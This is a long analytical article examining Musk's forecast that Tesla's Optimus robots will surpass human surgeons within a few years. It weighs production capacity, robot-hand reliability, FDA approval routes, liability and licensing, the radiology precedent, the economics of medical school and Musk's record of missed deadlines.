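Tesla's cars collect data whenever customers drive them, but Tesla has no comparable fleet of robots. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI work, told investors that Optimus would first learn from people. Tesla can record its factory workers, use videos from the internet and have a special team demonstrate tasks carefully. Large numbers of robots would then practise in what Tesla calls the Optimus Academy and learn from their successes and failures. *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026) reports that the robots would also practise in simulation.

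Musk wants 10,000 to 20,000 robots in the academy. If each practised for 20 hours a day, they would collect 200,000 to 400,000 hours of experience daily. A surgeon who works 2,000 hours a year for 30 years has 60,000 hours, so the robots would accumulate the equivalent of three to seven surgical careers every day. This is the best argument for Musk's timetable, because the robots would pool what they learn.

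But the robots would be practising factory and household tasks. A robot can drop a box a thousand times and learn from each failure, but to learn to stop a bleed, it needs something that bleeds and a reliable way to judge the result. Factory workers and most internet videos can't provide either.

### The triple exponential

Musk's explanation for such rapid progress was a "triple exponential". AI software, AI chips and the robot's mechanical dexterity all improve exponentially, he argued, and they multiply one another:

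usefulness = software × chips × dexterity

If each factor doubles every year, usefulness grows eightfold a year (2 × 2 × 2) and 512-fold in three years. Robots would then help build more robots, adding to that growth.

If dexterity improves by only 10% a year while software and chips each double every year, the product of the three still grows 4.4-fold a year, or 85-fold in three years. Under Musk's formula, then, better software and chips largely make up for slow progress in dexterity. That is hard to believe of surgery, because knowing exactly where to cut doesn't help if the hand slips. For work like this, usefulness is closer to the smallest of the three factors than to their product, so it would rise by only a third in three years (1.1³ = 1.33).

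The formula also counts some progress twice, since a faster chip helps mainly by running better software. Chip progress is at least easy to measure. Tesla plans to put its AI5 chip in Optimus around April 2027, and 胡 reports that the chip will have roughly ten times the computing power of AI4, which Tesla first put in cars in 2023. A tenfold increase over four years is about 1.8-fold a year, close to doubling. Tesla has published no comparable figure for dexterity.

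Robots that build robots could speed up assembly. If each one did enough work to add another robot every year, 1,000 robots would become 8,000 in three years. But assembly robots don't increase the supply of gears or chips. Musk told investors that Optimus had no existing supply chain, so Tesla has had to create one or make the parts itself. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports that the robot has about 10,000 parts and that output depends on whichever is scarcest.

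Musk also expects a shortage of AI chips and wants to solve it with Terafab, a chip factory that Tesla plans with SpaceX. Terafab should reach volume production in late 2028, around when his surgical deadline expires. Tesla may not need it for the first million robots, because it already obtains AI chips in large numbers. It delivered about 1.75 million cars in the year to June 2026, each with an AI computer.

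### Hands that wear out

The hand is currently the bottleneck for Optimus. On the October earnings call, an Optimus engineer named it as one of the hardest pieces of hardware and said its custom gears might not be reliable enough. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that Musk agreed. The fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but tough enough to survive constant use, and unlike human skin they don't heal. Musk also listed the AI and the robot's durability as unsolved, including making sure it doesn't wear out after a month.

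A robot with so many parts can break down often even if each part is very reliable. If each of 10,000 parts had a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing and stopping the robot, the robot would have a 1% chance of breaking down on any given day, or about one breakdown every 100 days. A fleet of a million would have about 10,000 breakdowns a day. Such breakdowns would be easier to tolerate in a warehouse than in an operating theatre.

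Tesla does not appear to have published a success or failure rate for any task. Its American competitor Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant over about 1,250 hours of operation, with over 99% placed correctly. That is impressive for a humanoid, but it allows for up to 900 mistakes in a task that hardly varies. The component that failed most often was the forearm, which has to fit many motors and cables into a small space.

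Lambert thinks the Chinese carmaker XPeng and Hyundai's Boston Dynamics are at least as far along as Tesla, although Musk says nobody is close. Both companies are struggling with the same hardware, so the delay is probably due more to the difficulty of building robot hands than to anything particular to Tesla.

Musk expects Tesla to solve these problems around the end of 2027. If it does, the company would have one year, or two under the later date he gave on the podcast, to turn a robot fit for industrial work into one that outperforms the best surgeons.

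### Targets since 2022

Tesla has met some of its targets for Optimus. It showed a working prototype in September 2022, as it had promised the year before. According to Hawkins (2026), in *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings*, Tesla promised in January 2026 to start its first Optimus production line before the end of the year, and did so more than two months early. Tesla calls the robots from this line the first it has built to production quality.

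Tesla has done much worse on its quantity and sales targets. In January 2025 Musk said Tesla's internal plan was to build about 10,000 robots that year, though he doubted it would reach the full number and expected several thousand. Tesla then changed the plan to 5,000 for 2025 and 50,000 for 2026, and Longport cites reports that Musk gave up the 2025 target mainly because of the robot's hand. In October 2025 he promised to unveil version 3 in February or March and to have a million-unit production line by the end of 2026, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025).

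| Date | Promise | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Production in 2023, if all went well | Began in October 2026 |
| September 2022 | Orders open in three to five years | Not open, but the period runs to September 2027 |
| April 2024 | Outside sales possible by the end of 2025 | Now due around the end of 2027 |
| January 2025 | Roughly 10,000 robots in 2025, or at least several thousand | Target cut to 5,000, then reportedly abandoned |
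| 2025 | 50,000 robots in 2026 | No output published; high-volume line began in October |
| October 2025 | Version 3 unveiled in February or March 2026 | Video of unscripted tasks still to come in October |
| October 2025 | Million-a-year line by the end of 2026 | Mostly installed, but at least a year from full speed |
| January 2026 | Production line started before the end of 2026 | Met |

The date for outside sales is the most informative, because Musk has given it more than once. In April 2024, it was 20 months away. Thirty months later, it was 14 months away, so the wait had shortened by only six months. At that rate, the first outside customer would receive a robot in 2032. The current date is somewhat more credible than the old one, because Tesla now has a factory and had only prototypes then.

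Musk has become more cautious when he speaks to investors. In the summer he said he wanted to "calibrate people correctly" and warned that output would stay low for a long time before it rose. At the shareholder meeting on 3 December, he forecast that Tesla would make a very useful robot at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). He also said Optimus could reach homes in roughly a year. That is more ambitious than the October plan to begin with industrial customers, because a home is much less predictable than a factory.

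### More robots than surgeons

In 2015 Holmer and colleagues estimated in The Lancet Global Health that the world had about 1.1 million specialist surgeons, not counting nearly 500,000 obstetricians. The number has probably grown since, so 1.1 million is a low threshold for testing Musk's forecast.

Nobody outside Tesla knows how many Optimus robots exist. Tesla's third-quarter report left the robot's production capacity blank, and EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026) notes that Tesla set no production target either. If Tesla has 1,000 robots at the end of 2026, the total has to grow 33-fold a year to reach 1.1 million by the end of 2028, or about tenfold a year to reach it by the end of 2029. If it has 10,000, the total has to grow about tenfold a year to meet the 2028 date, or about fivefold a year to meet the 2029 date.

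Factory capacity gives a more realistic picture. At full speed, the Fremont line would produce about 20,000 robots a week, and Musk said in October that reaching this would take at least a year. The table assumes that Tesla made 20 robots a week in October 2026, that output then grew by a constant percentage each week until it reached 20,000, and that no robot wore out:

| Time to reach 20,000 a week | Robots built by the end of 2028 | Robots built by the end of 2029 |
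|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.4 million | 2.4 million |
| Two years | 0.5 million | 1.6 million |
| Three years | 0.07 million | 0.7 million |

Tesla could therefore build more robots than there are surgeons by the end of 2028, but only if the production line reaches full speed almost as early as Musk thinks possible. If the ramp takes two years, Tesla would pass 1.1 million robots during 2029.

The Model 3, Tesla's first mass-market car, took about four years from the start of production to reach a million sales. At that pace, Optimus would reach a million in late 2030, and Musk expects the robot to be the hardest product Tesla has ever scaled up. A second factory in Austin could help. Tesla hopes to build up to 10 million units a year of the next version, Optimus 4, at that factory, but it is still under construction, according to National Business Daily, a Chinese newspaper.

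Most of these robots would go to factories, but that may not matter for Musk's claim. If Tesla had software that could perform surgery better than any surgeon, and if the robots' standard hands were good enough, it could install the software on every robot overnight. A million warehouse robots would then have the skill of great surgeons, even if none worked in a hospital. Building enough robots is therefore the easier part of the forecast, and Tesla could do it in 2029 or 2030, but surgical skill is much further from anything the company has shown.

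### What Musk stands to gain

Musk could earn more if Tesla delivers robots. In November 2025, shareholders approved a pay award of up to about 424 million Tesla shares in 12 equal portions, which could be worth roughly $1 trillion if he meets every goal within ten years. To earn a portion, he has to meet an operating goal, such as delivering a million robots, and raise Tesla's market value to a set level, starting at $2 trillion. Each portion is about 35 million shares, which had a market value of $15 billion on 3 December, although the award's terms deduct part of that.

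National Business Daily puts Musk's disclosed pay for 2025 at about $158 billion. Most of that is presumably the estimated value of this award, which he has not yet earned.

Tesla was worth about $1.68 trillion on 3 December, some 520 times its profit over the previous four quarters. Investors pay that much because they expect new businesses to become enormous. Musk told them at the meeting that Optimus, which brings in nothing today, could eventually bring in 80% of Tesla's revenue. If people believe the forecast, the share price can rise long before the robots work, which gives Musk a reason to be optimistic in public.

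The robot goal also gives Musk a reason to deliver, since only delivered robots count towards the million. But the award pays the same for a robot that carries boxes as for one that performs surgery. Musk also has until 2035 to deliver a million robots of any kind, whereas on the podcast he expected more than a million great surgeons by the end of 2028.

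## Medical approval, liability and the value of medical school

A robot that operated better than any surgeon still could not start treating Americans right away. Its maker would need regulatory approval to sell it, someone would have to be legally liable for its mistakes, and state laws allow only licensed people to perform surgery. These obstacles could keep surgeons employed for years after the technology is good enough, which matters to anyone deciding whether to follow Musk's advice and skip medical school.

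### Getting a robot past the FDA

The FDA has three main routes to market for devices that carry more than a low risk:

| Route | Which devices | What the maker has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Moderate risk, with a similar device already on sale | The new device is substantially equivalent to the old one | MediBot needle driver, a stitching instrument |
| De Novo | Moderate risk, with no similar device on sale | Rules for this type of device can keep it reasonably safe and effective | Ottava, a teleoperated robot from Johnson & Johnson |
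| Premarket approval | High risk | The device itself is safe and effective, usually from clinical trials | Lasers that correct vision |

The review itself takes months. The review of the stitching instrument took four months, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026). The FDA received the Ottava request on 18 December 2025, and Johnson & Johnson announced the authorization 216 days later, on 22 July 2026, as reported in BNN Bloomberg's *Johnson & Johnson’s robotic surgery device gets US marketing authorization* (2026). The law gives the FDA 120 days for such a review.

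Development and testing take much longer. Johnson & Johnson unveiled Ottava in November 2020, so the robot took almost six years to reach the market, even though a surgeon controls its movements. MedTech Dive (2025) reported that Medtronic unveiled its Hugo robot in 2019 and won its first US clearance in December 2025. That clearance covered only urology, because companies usually have to add types of surgery one at a time.

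Medtronic's US urology trial had 137 patients. If none of them suffered a particular injury, its true rate could still be about 2% (3/137 = 0.022, by a common rule of thumb). The FDA can accept that uncertainty for a robot under a surgeon's control because surgeons have used similar machines on millions of people, but an autonomous robot would have no such record.

It would probably need premarket approval, as did the eye lasers that Musk cited as a model of automated surgery. An American surgeon first treated a sighted eye with one in 1988, and the FDA approved the first laser for correcting vision in 1995.

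If Tesla had a finished robot and permission to test it on people on 1 January 2028, it would need about 4,600 patients to show that the robot caused half as many serious complications as specialist surgeons (1% instead of 2%). If 20 hospitals each enrolled five patients a week, recruitment would take 46 weeks. After three months of follow-up and a seven-month review, approval for a single type of operation would come in September 2029. The FDA doesn't require a device to beat the best surgeons, so a smaller trial might be enough for approval, but it could not show that Musk was right.

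Musk's three-year forecast was about surgical skill, and a robot could have that skill before regulators approve its use. His promise of excellent care for everyone depends on both the skill and the approval.

### Rules still in draft

The FDA is only starting to work out how to judge autonomous robots. In September it published 50 pages of draft guidance on robotically *assisted* devices, covering topics such as control delays, clinical data and training (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). Industry and patient groups have already asked for changes, including on animal testing and simulation (RAPS, *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*). The agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year also include guidance on AI and surgical robots (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

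On 2 and 3 December the FDA held a workshop on autonomous and remotely operated robots. Its announcement, *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026), says the purpose was to learn from manufacturers, doctors and patients how to weigh benefits and risks. The FDA has authorized more than 50 robotic systems, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*, but nearly all of those it cleared up to 2023 leave the surgeon in control.

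An FDA discussion paper of 18 August on medical devices that use generative AI gives the best idea of where the rules may go. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that it covers both testing before a device goes on sale and monitoring afterward. Under the proposal, the FDA would ask for more evidence the more a device matters to the patient's health and the more it does on its own. A robot surgeon would rank near the top on both measures. Katten (2026), another law firm, stresses that the paper invites comment and sets no policy.

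Software updates also complicate approval. SAGES, a society of American surgeons who specialize in the digestive system and keyhole surgery, points out that officials designed the existing device classes for tools whose functions stay fixed. A robot that learns from every operation would keep changing after it was approved. The FDA now lets a company agree in advance on certain kinds of update, but teaching a warehouse robot to perform surgery would hardly qualify, so Tesla would need a new approval before that robot operated on a patient.

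### Who answers for an injury

Suppose a robot cuts a patient's main bile duct while removing the gallbladder. If a surgeon was supervising, the patient's lawyer would ask whether a careful surgeon would have stopped the robot in time. Surgeons generally accept final responsibility as "captain of the ship", according to *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a SAGES white paper. The manufacturer could also be liable if it tested the software poorly or failed to warn of a known weakness, such as difficulty with unusual anatomy.

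*Medical liability in paediatric robotic surgery* adds the hospital, the assistant at the table and the nurses to those who might be liable, because setting up and watching the robot takes a team. Courts would then have to separate human error from a fault in the machine. Recordings of the robot's movements could make this easier than it is after an ordinary operation.

A patient injured by a robot operating without a surgeon couldn't sue the robot, because it is not a legal person. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* lists the manufacturer, the developer, the hospital and whoever maintained the system as the likely defendants. But a patient who sues a manufacturer usually has to prove a defect. A robot that injures one bile duct in 1,000 operations may have no identifiable defect and may be safer than the surgeons it replaced.

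In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled that premarket approval, the strictest review for medical devices, blocks most state-law claims that a device was unsafe. Patients can sue more freely over devices that went through the 510(k) route. Unless Congress changed the law, patients injured by a surgical robot with premarket approval could therefore have fewer ways to claim against its maker. In the European Union, by contrast, member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt rules that treat software, including AI, as a product whose maker is liable for defects without proof of negligence.

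Liability would probably not stop a company with a good robot. If robots performed all 700,000 gallbladder removals that Americans have each year and injured the main bile duct in 0.15% of them, half the usual rate, they would cause 1,050 injuries. Paying every injured patient $500,000 would cost $525 million, or $750 per operation. A manufacturer could add that to the price and still charge much less than an American hospital does today. It could even promise automatic compensation, so patients wouldn't have to prove anything.

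### Operating without a licensed surgeon

US states decide who may practise medicine, and FDA approval of a device doesn't change that. Every state requires a licence to perform surgery, and none licenses a machine. Hospitals that treat Medicare patients also have to specify which practitioners may perform which operations. A surgeon can let a robot carry out part of an operation, as eye surgeons do with lasers, but no law currently allows a robot to perform surgery without a responsible surgeon.

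States can make exceptions. In January 2026, Utah began letting an AI system from the company Doctronic renew some prescriptions without a doctor's decision, under a programme that waives rules for experiments. Renewing a blood-pressure pill is very different from surgery, since a pharmacist or doctor can correct a mistake the next day. But the experiment shows that a state government can act within months once it wants to.

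### "Not the US obviously"

On the podcast, Diamandis said that the best surgeon would be available in African villages for the cost of the machine and its electricity. Dave Blundin then asked where robot surgery would start and added, "Not the US obviously." Diamandis joked that it would start at Tesla's factory.

Earlier cases support Blundin. Canadian clinics corrected Americans' eyesight with lasers before the FDA approved the treatment. Surgeons in Chile first used Hugo on a patient in June 2021, and Europe approved it that October, four years before the United States. In *Telerobotic surgery is advancing around the world. Will the US embrace it?*, Kelly (2026) describes companies preparing for operations in which the surgeon may be hundreds of miles from the patient.

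A robot that operates without a surgeon might be harder to get approved in Europe. Private organizations called notified bodies check medical devices there. MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices* explains that a robot's autonomy affects how much clinical evidence its maker needs. EU rules put treatment devices that diagnose and then act on their own, such as automatic defibrillators, in the highest risk class. A robot that decided where to cut would probably be in the same class. The EU's AI Act will also require that people be able to oversee this kind of medical AI, once that part of the law takes effect.

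China puts surgical robots in its highest risk class too, and its national regulator normally expects clinical trials. China has reasons to move quickly, since its robot manufacturers are strong and its government supports them. But those manufacturers compete with Tesla, so an early start in China might not involve Optimus.

There is a reasonable moral case for starting in a poor country. Where no surgeon is available, a robot that is worse than an American specialist could still save someone with a burst appendix. But the patient also needs anaesthesia, clean instruments, blood and reliable electricity, which a village without a surgeon often lacks too. A human surgeon could instead operate through a remotely controlled robot, with much the same equipment and far less legal trouble. Local regulators would also have good reason to object if a company tested its robot on people with no alternative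 in order to sell it to rich countries later.

### How doctors responded

The most quoted reply came from Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, who said in The Independent's *Elon Musk says AI surgeons will be better than humans* that the "claim is not credible". Caplan expects robot doctors eventually, but not in widespread use for "many, many years".

Caplan's best argument is that comparing the results of robots and surgeons would take years, which the trial arithmetic above supports. Two other arguments are weaker. Caplan said people vary too much for accurate programming, but the newest surgical robots learn from recordings instead of hand-written rules. Caplan also said robot taxis still could not drive safely in cities. Waymo's driverless taxis were already carrying passengers in several American cities, with fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, according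 to the company's data. They took well over a decade to develop, though, which supports Caplan's general point about speed.

A British surgical trainee wrote in Future Medicine's *Three Years to Redundancy?* (2026) that Musk's claim seemed laughable at first. After taking it seriously, the trainee concluded that autonomous surgery, if it came, would use tightly regulated, purpose-built machines instead of humanoids. Most health technology companies are building tools that help surgeons, since these fit existing rules and reach the market sooner. The Royal College of Surgeons of England took the same view of the near future in December 2025, when it published a framework for training and overseeing surgeons who use robots.

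Surgeons are open to the technology. The trainee cites an international survey in which 97% were willing to use AI in their work and 80% expected it to improve surgery, though 53% had serious ethical concerns. SAGES notes that some staplers already sense how far they have compressed the tissue, and it thinks regulators need to catch up with increasing autonomy.

*At the cutting edge*, a 2025 paper on autonomous surgery, expects surgeons to move from performing operations to supervising them, and warns that they could lose their skills. If a surgeon oversaw 500 robotic operations a year and the robot needed help in 1% of them, the surgeon would take over five times a year, probably in the hardest cases. Someone with so little practice might do worse than a surgeon who operates every day. Hospitals would have to keep some surgeons operating, or train them on simulators as airlines train pilots.

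Martin Pham, a neurosurgeon at the University of California San Diego, said robotics could "never replace surgical judgment", according to Moneywise's *Elon Musk calls medical school 'pointless'* (2026). "Never" is too strong. Deciding whether to operate depends mostly on information and reasoning, where AI has improved fastest, so it may be easier to automate than the operation itself.

### What happened to radiologists

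In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, made a similar prediction about radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans. He said that people should stop training radiologists, and thought it obvious that AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten.

The number of radiologists in the UK has instead grown by 28% over the past five years, or about 5% a year, according to Future Medicine. Hinton has acknowledged that the timeline was wrong. In the United States, radiologists earned about $520,000 on average in 2025, 48% more than in 2015, the writer Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year.

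AI did arrive in radiology, which accounts for about three quarters of the AI devices that the FDA has authorized. But most of these devices check for one or a few problems in one kind of scan. Interpreting images is also only part of the job, and took up 36% of radiologists' time in a study that Mousa cites. Radiologists also advise other doctors, check that scans are safe, perform procedures and teach. If AI halved the time they spent on images, their current work would take 18% less time, so each radiologist could do 22% more (1 / 0.82 = 1.22). If demand grew by 5% a year, it would absorb that extra capacity in about four years.

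A student who gave up on radiology in 2016 because of Hinton's advice made an expensive mistake. After four years of medical school and five of further training, that student could have become a radiologist in 2025, when hospitals were struggling to fill vacancies.

The precedent is bad for Musk's timetable, because reading scans is the sort of computer work he expects AI to take over first. It is weaker evidence about the 2030s, because today's general models can attempt to write a full report, discuss it with a surgeon and compare it with the patient's history, which the narrow programs of the past decade could not do. The number of radiologists could still fall, a decade or more later than Hinton predicted.

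### A student who starts in 2026

Someone who entered a US medical school in the summer of 2026 will graduate in 2030. She could finish training as a family doctor in 2033. General surgery takes at least five years after medical school, so she would finish in 2035, and neurosurgery takes seven, so she would finish in 2037. She might then work until the 2060s.

Her surgical training would be wasted only if robots outperformed surgeons at most operations, including emergencies, by about 2035. The FDA would also have to approve the robots for each type of surgery, states would have to let them work without a surgeon, and hospitals would have to buy them and need few people to supervise them. Her medical degree would also have to be useless for anything else. If robots took over only planned operations, she would still have trauma patients to treat.

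A surgeon could recover the cost of her training within a few years of finishing it. Suppose a student starts medical school in 2026, spends $60,000 a year on tuition and living costs, and gives up a job that pays $80,000. Four years would cost her $560,000. Five years of surgical training at $70,000 a year, instead of $100,000 elsewhere, would cost another $150,000. If she then earned $430,000 a year as a surgeon instead of $120,000 elsewhere, she would recover the $710,000 in 2.3 years, by late 2037, before tax and interest. If robots replaced her in 2045, her career would be shorter, but the training would not have been a financial loss.

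Musk's own forecast makes medical school look better in one respect. If AI takes office jobs first, the $80,000 job a student gives up may not last, so she loses less by studying. A licensed job that involves touching patients is among those likely to survive longest. The main danger is debt, because a student who borrows $300,000 and sees surgeons' pay collapse in 2036 would be much worse off than one whose parents or government paid.

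Surgical specialists, including obstetricians, make up only about 15% of US doctors, and even they spend much of the week seeing patients in clinics and on wards. Even if Musk's prediction about Optimus came true, medical school would become pointless for the other 85% only if AI could also examine, diagnose, treat and reassure people, and the public were willing to rely on it.

Musk extended "pointless" to all education. In The Singju Post's transcript, he said earlier that his children at college recognized they could learn just as much on their own. That may be a good argument for studying programming or history outside college, but a medical student can't practise examining an abdomen on a phone, and no state will license her without a degree. AI tutors could still make medical school shorter and cheaper, which would be a better answer to Musk's complaint about the "super long time" it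 takes to train a doctor.

### AI as a diagnostician

Musk's case is stronger for diagnosis than for surgery, because diagnosis is mostly a matter of interpreting information. In a 2024 experiment by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76%, compared with 74% for those who could not and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The doctors using GPT-4 did worse than the model alone because they often ignored its good advice. Models have improved greatly since then.

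Written cases leave out the work of getting the facts from a patient. In a study published in February 2026, Oxford researchers gave 1,298 people medical scenarios to assess with or without a chatbot. The chatbots alone identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but people using them did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people using other methods. Chatbot users often left out important details. The study used models from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

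The best results for AI in ordinary care come from breast screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which included more than 100,000 women, AI helped radiologists find 29% more cancers and cut the work of reading scans by 44%. Women in the AI group later had 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, which suggests the extra detections mattered. In a study at 15 clinics in Nairobi, run by OpenAI and the clinics' owner, staff who had an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors. In both studies, a person made the final decision.

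In a Quinnipiac University poll from March, cited by Moneywise, 81% of Americans preferred to have a combination of AI and a person read their scans, while 3% were comfortable with AI alone. Opinions could change quickly once people know someone whose cancer AI caught early. Musk said on the podcast that he had given a recent MRI scan to Grok, and that neither Grok nor his doctors found anything wrong.

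### Shortages and applications

Musk is right that doctors are scarce. Moneywise reports a projected US shortfall of nearly 200,000 by 2037, as the population ages and older doctors retire. In 2024, the Association of American Medical Colleges projected a shortfall of at most 86,000 by 2036. Both projections depend on how much work each doctor can do, and AI might change that. The country has about a million doctors, so the larger shortfall would disappear if each could treat 20% more patients.

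At least 17 states have already made it easier for some foreign-trained doctors to practise without repeating their hospital training. US medical schools had more than 100,000 students in the 2025–26 academic year, and applications rose by 5.3%, the largest increase in a decade outside the pandemic. Those students applied before Musk spoke, so the figures don't measure his influence, but they do show that three years of ChatGPT had not put people off medicine.

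### Better care than the president's

Musk promised everyone better medical care than the president's, which on his timeline would arrive by around December 2030. The president has doctors on call day and night, a clinic at home, a suite at a military hospital and no waiting list. Part of that care is information, which AI could make widely available. Anyone with a phone can already ask a medical question at 3 a.m. and get a knowledgeable answer, and by 2030 the advice may well be better than any president's doctor could give in 2025.

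But a patient who is advised to have an operation needs somewhere to have it. The world's surgeons perform over 300 million operations a year, and a Lancet commission estimated in 2015 that poor countries needed another 143 million. A robot doing three operations a day, 300 days a year, would do 900 a year, so about half a million robots could handle the total. Tesla could conceivably build that many by 2030. Operating theatres, anaesthesia, laboratories and hospital beds would be harder to provide, and about 4.6 billion people still lack full access to basic health services.

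The promise also fails if even a few countries are slow to approve the robots or can't pay for them, because Musk said "everyone". But by the end of 2030, most people with a phone could plausibly have access to better medical *advice* than the president had in 2025. That would be an enormous gain, particularly for people who now have no doctor, though many of them would still need a human surgeon.

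## Musk's record of dated predictions

Some critics dismissed the dates Musk gave on the podcast because he has missed so many others. Gizmodo advised readers to take his forecast of AGI in 2026 "with a grain of salt", since he had said in 2024 that AGI would arrive in 2025. The Independent noted that Musk had once suggested the first production Optimus robots could be ready in 2023, and quoted the bioethicist Arthur Caplan calling him "too optimistic". In late December, before the episode came out, Wayt (2025) wrote in *How Elon Musk’s Promises for Self-Driving, AI and Robots Clashed With Reality* that Musk has long set aggressive deadlines that his companies don't meet, whether one considers him a visionary or a liar.

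Gizmodo added that Musk's predictions mainly show that he needs money. He may give early dates to attract investors or because he is sincerely optimistic. Either way, savers and medical students mostly need to know how early his dates usually are.

### How often Musk is on time

The New York Times reviewed more than 69,000 of Musk's posts and public comments from the past 15 years and found 602 business goals with a deadline. According to NDTV, he met about 19% of them on time, 35% came late or never, 33% were impossible to verify, and 13% were not yet due. Among the goals with a known outcome, he met about 35% on time (19 / (19 + 35)). Musk told Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he aims for deadlines he has about a 50% chance of meeting. His 35% rate is below that standard, but closer to it than the 19% figure for all goals.

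The Daily Beast reports that more than 60 of the goals concern self-driving cars and robotaxis, so the count includes much the same failure many times. But even if all 60 were misses, leaving them out would raise the 35% only to about 43%.

SpaceX has done better. Of roughly 150 goals, it met about 32% within a year of the target date, and it met about 19% more than a year late or not at all. Among goals with a known outcome, 63% were met within a year of the target date, although this measure is more generous because it allows a year's delay.

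Musk's record has also worsened. He met nearly three quarters of the goals he announced in 2015 but fewer than half of those from 2020. According to FlowingData (2026), the number of goals he meets each year has changed little in the past five years, while he has made more promises.

Robert Zubrin, an aerospace engineer and former friend, told the Times that Musk had become "not too careful about how close his remarks are to the truth". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, calls him an "unreliable narrator" who often says things that anyone could easily disprove. Listeners can adjust for Musk's early dates by adding a few years, but they can't correct false statements that way.

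### How late he is

Counting missed deadlines treats a delay of one week like a delay of ten years. A slip ratio shows how late something was compared with how long it was supposed to take:

slip ratio = actual time from announcement to delivery / promised time

In April 2011 SpaceX announced the Falcon Heavy, a large rocket made from three Falcon 9 boosters. SpaceX said it would arrive at its launch site by the end of 2012 and fly soon afterwards. If that meant January 2013, SpaceX had promised a flight within 21 months. The rocket first flew in February 2018, after 82 months, so its slip ratio is 82 / 21 = 3.9. If "soon afterwards" meant by the end of 2013, the ratio is 2.6.

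People who list Musk's predictions tend to pick the failures, so the table below selects projects by a rule. It includes every new vehicle that Tesla has unveiled with a date since 2017, Tesla's robotaxi service, four SpaceX projects, and the brain implant from Musk's company Neuralink. The promised date is the one Musk or his company gave when announcing the project. Two projects had no dated announcement, so the table uses an early forecast for Mars and, for reused boosters, what Musk said after SpaceX first landed one at sea. A promise for a given year is counted as due at the end of December.

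| Project | Announced | Promised | Outcome by early December 2026 | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon Heavy | April 2011 | First flight around January 2013 | February 2018 | 3.9 |
| People on Mars | 2011 | 2021 at best, 2031 at worst | Nobody has gone | At least 1.5 on the best case |
| Starlink satellite internet | January 2015 | Service in about five years | Public trial in October 2020 | 1.2 |
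| Reused Falcon 9 booster | April 2016 | Second flight by June 2016 | March 2017 | 5.5 |
| Semi, an electric truck | November 2017 | Production in 2019 | October 2022 | 2.4 |
| Roadster, a sports car | November 2017 | Production in 2020 | Now planned for 2028 | At least 2.9 |
| Model Y, a family car | March 2019 | Deliveries in autumn 2020 | March 2020 | 0.6 |
| Robotaxis | April 2019 | Over a million in 2020 | Driverless in eight cities, with far fewer cars | At least 4.6 |
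| Neuralink implant | July 2019 | First patient by the end of 2020 | January 2024 | 3.2 |
| Cybertruck, a pickup | November 2019 | Production in late 2021 | First deliveries in November 2023 | 1.9 |
| Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel | October 2024 | Production in 2026 | April 2026 | 0.7 |

Only the Model Y and the Cybercab arrived on time. If Musk really had a 50% chance of meeting each deadline, and the projects were independent, he would meet two or fewer only about 3% of the time.

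The median slip ratio of the eight finished projects is 2.1. That makes Musk's record look better than it is, because it leaves out the three unfinished projects, whose ratios are still growing. The median for all 11 will be between 2.4, if Tesla and SpaceX finish the other three today, and 3.2, if they never do.

Those ratios, applied to the three years Musk gave for robot surgeons, move the date from December 2028 to between early 2033 and mid-2035. With the four years he settled on later in the conversation, the range is mid-2035 to late 2038.

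Adding the table's median delay of 34 months, instead of multiplying by the typical ratio, would move the surgeon prediction to an earlier date, October 2031. Ratios make small delays on promises with short deadlines look worse than they were. The reused booster has the highest ratio of any finished project, but it was nine months late, the same as Starlink.

These dates offer little reassurance to someone who started medical school in 2026 and would finish training as a general surgeon in 2035. Her career would still be in trouble if Musk were wrong only by his usual margin. She has more reason to hope that robot surgeons remain unfinished, like some of the projects in the table, or that regulators and hospitals delay their use.

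### What the ratio leaves out

Most of the milestones in the table are firsts, such as a first flight or a first patient, but Musk's surgery forecast requires robots that are better than any human and outnumber surgeons. The closest equivalent is his promise of a million robotaxis. By October 2026, Tesla's robotaxis had driven about 3.3 million miles with no supervisor in the car, equivalent to just over three miles each for a fleet of a million.

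Musk also predicted for years that self-driving cars were close, and those predictions did not come true. In October 2015 he said Tesla would have a fully autonomous car in about three years, and two months later he said about two years. In November 2018 he expected it the next year. Each year from 2020 to 2023, he expected it by the end of that year. In July 2023 he said, "I've been wrong in the past, I may be wrong this time."

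Musk himself explained the difficulty in 2017, when he said nobody should feel comfortable falling asleep in a car that crashed once in a thousand trips. Such a car would look almost finished in a demonstration, but even if its reliability doubled every year, it would need ten years to get down to one crash in a million trips. A surgical robot could likewise spend years handling ordinary gallbladders well while engineers worked on the rare patients whose anatomy it misread.

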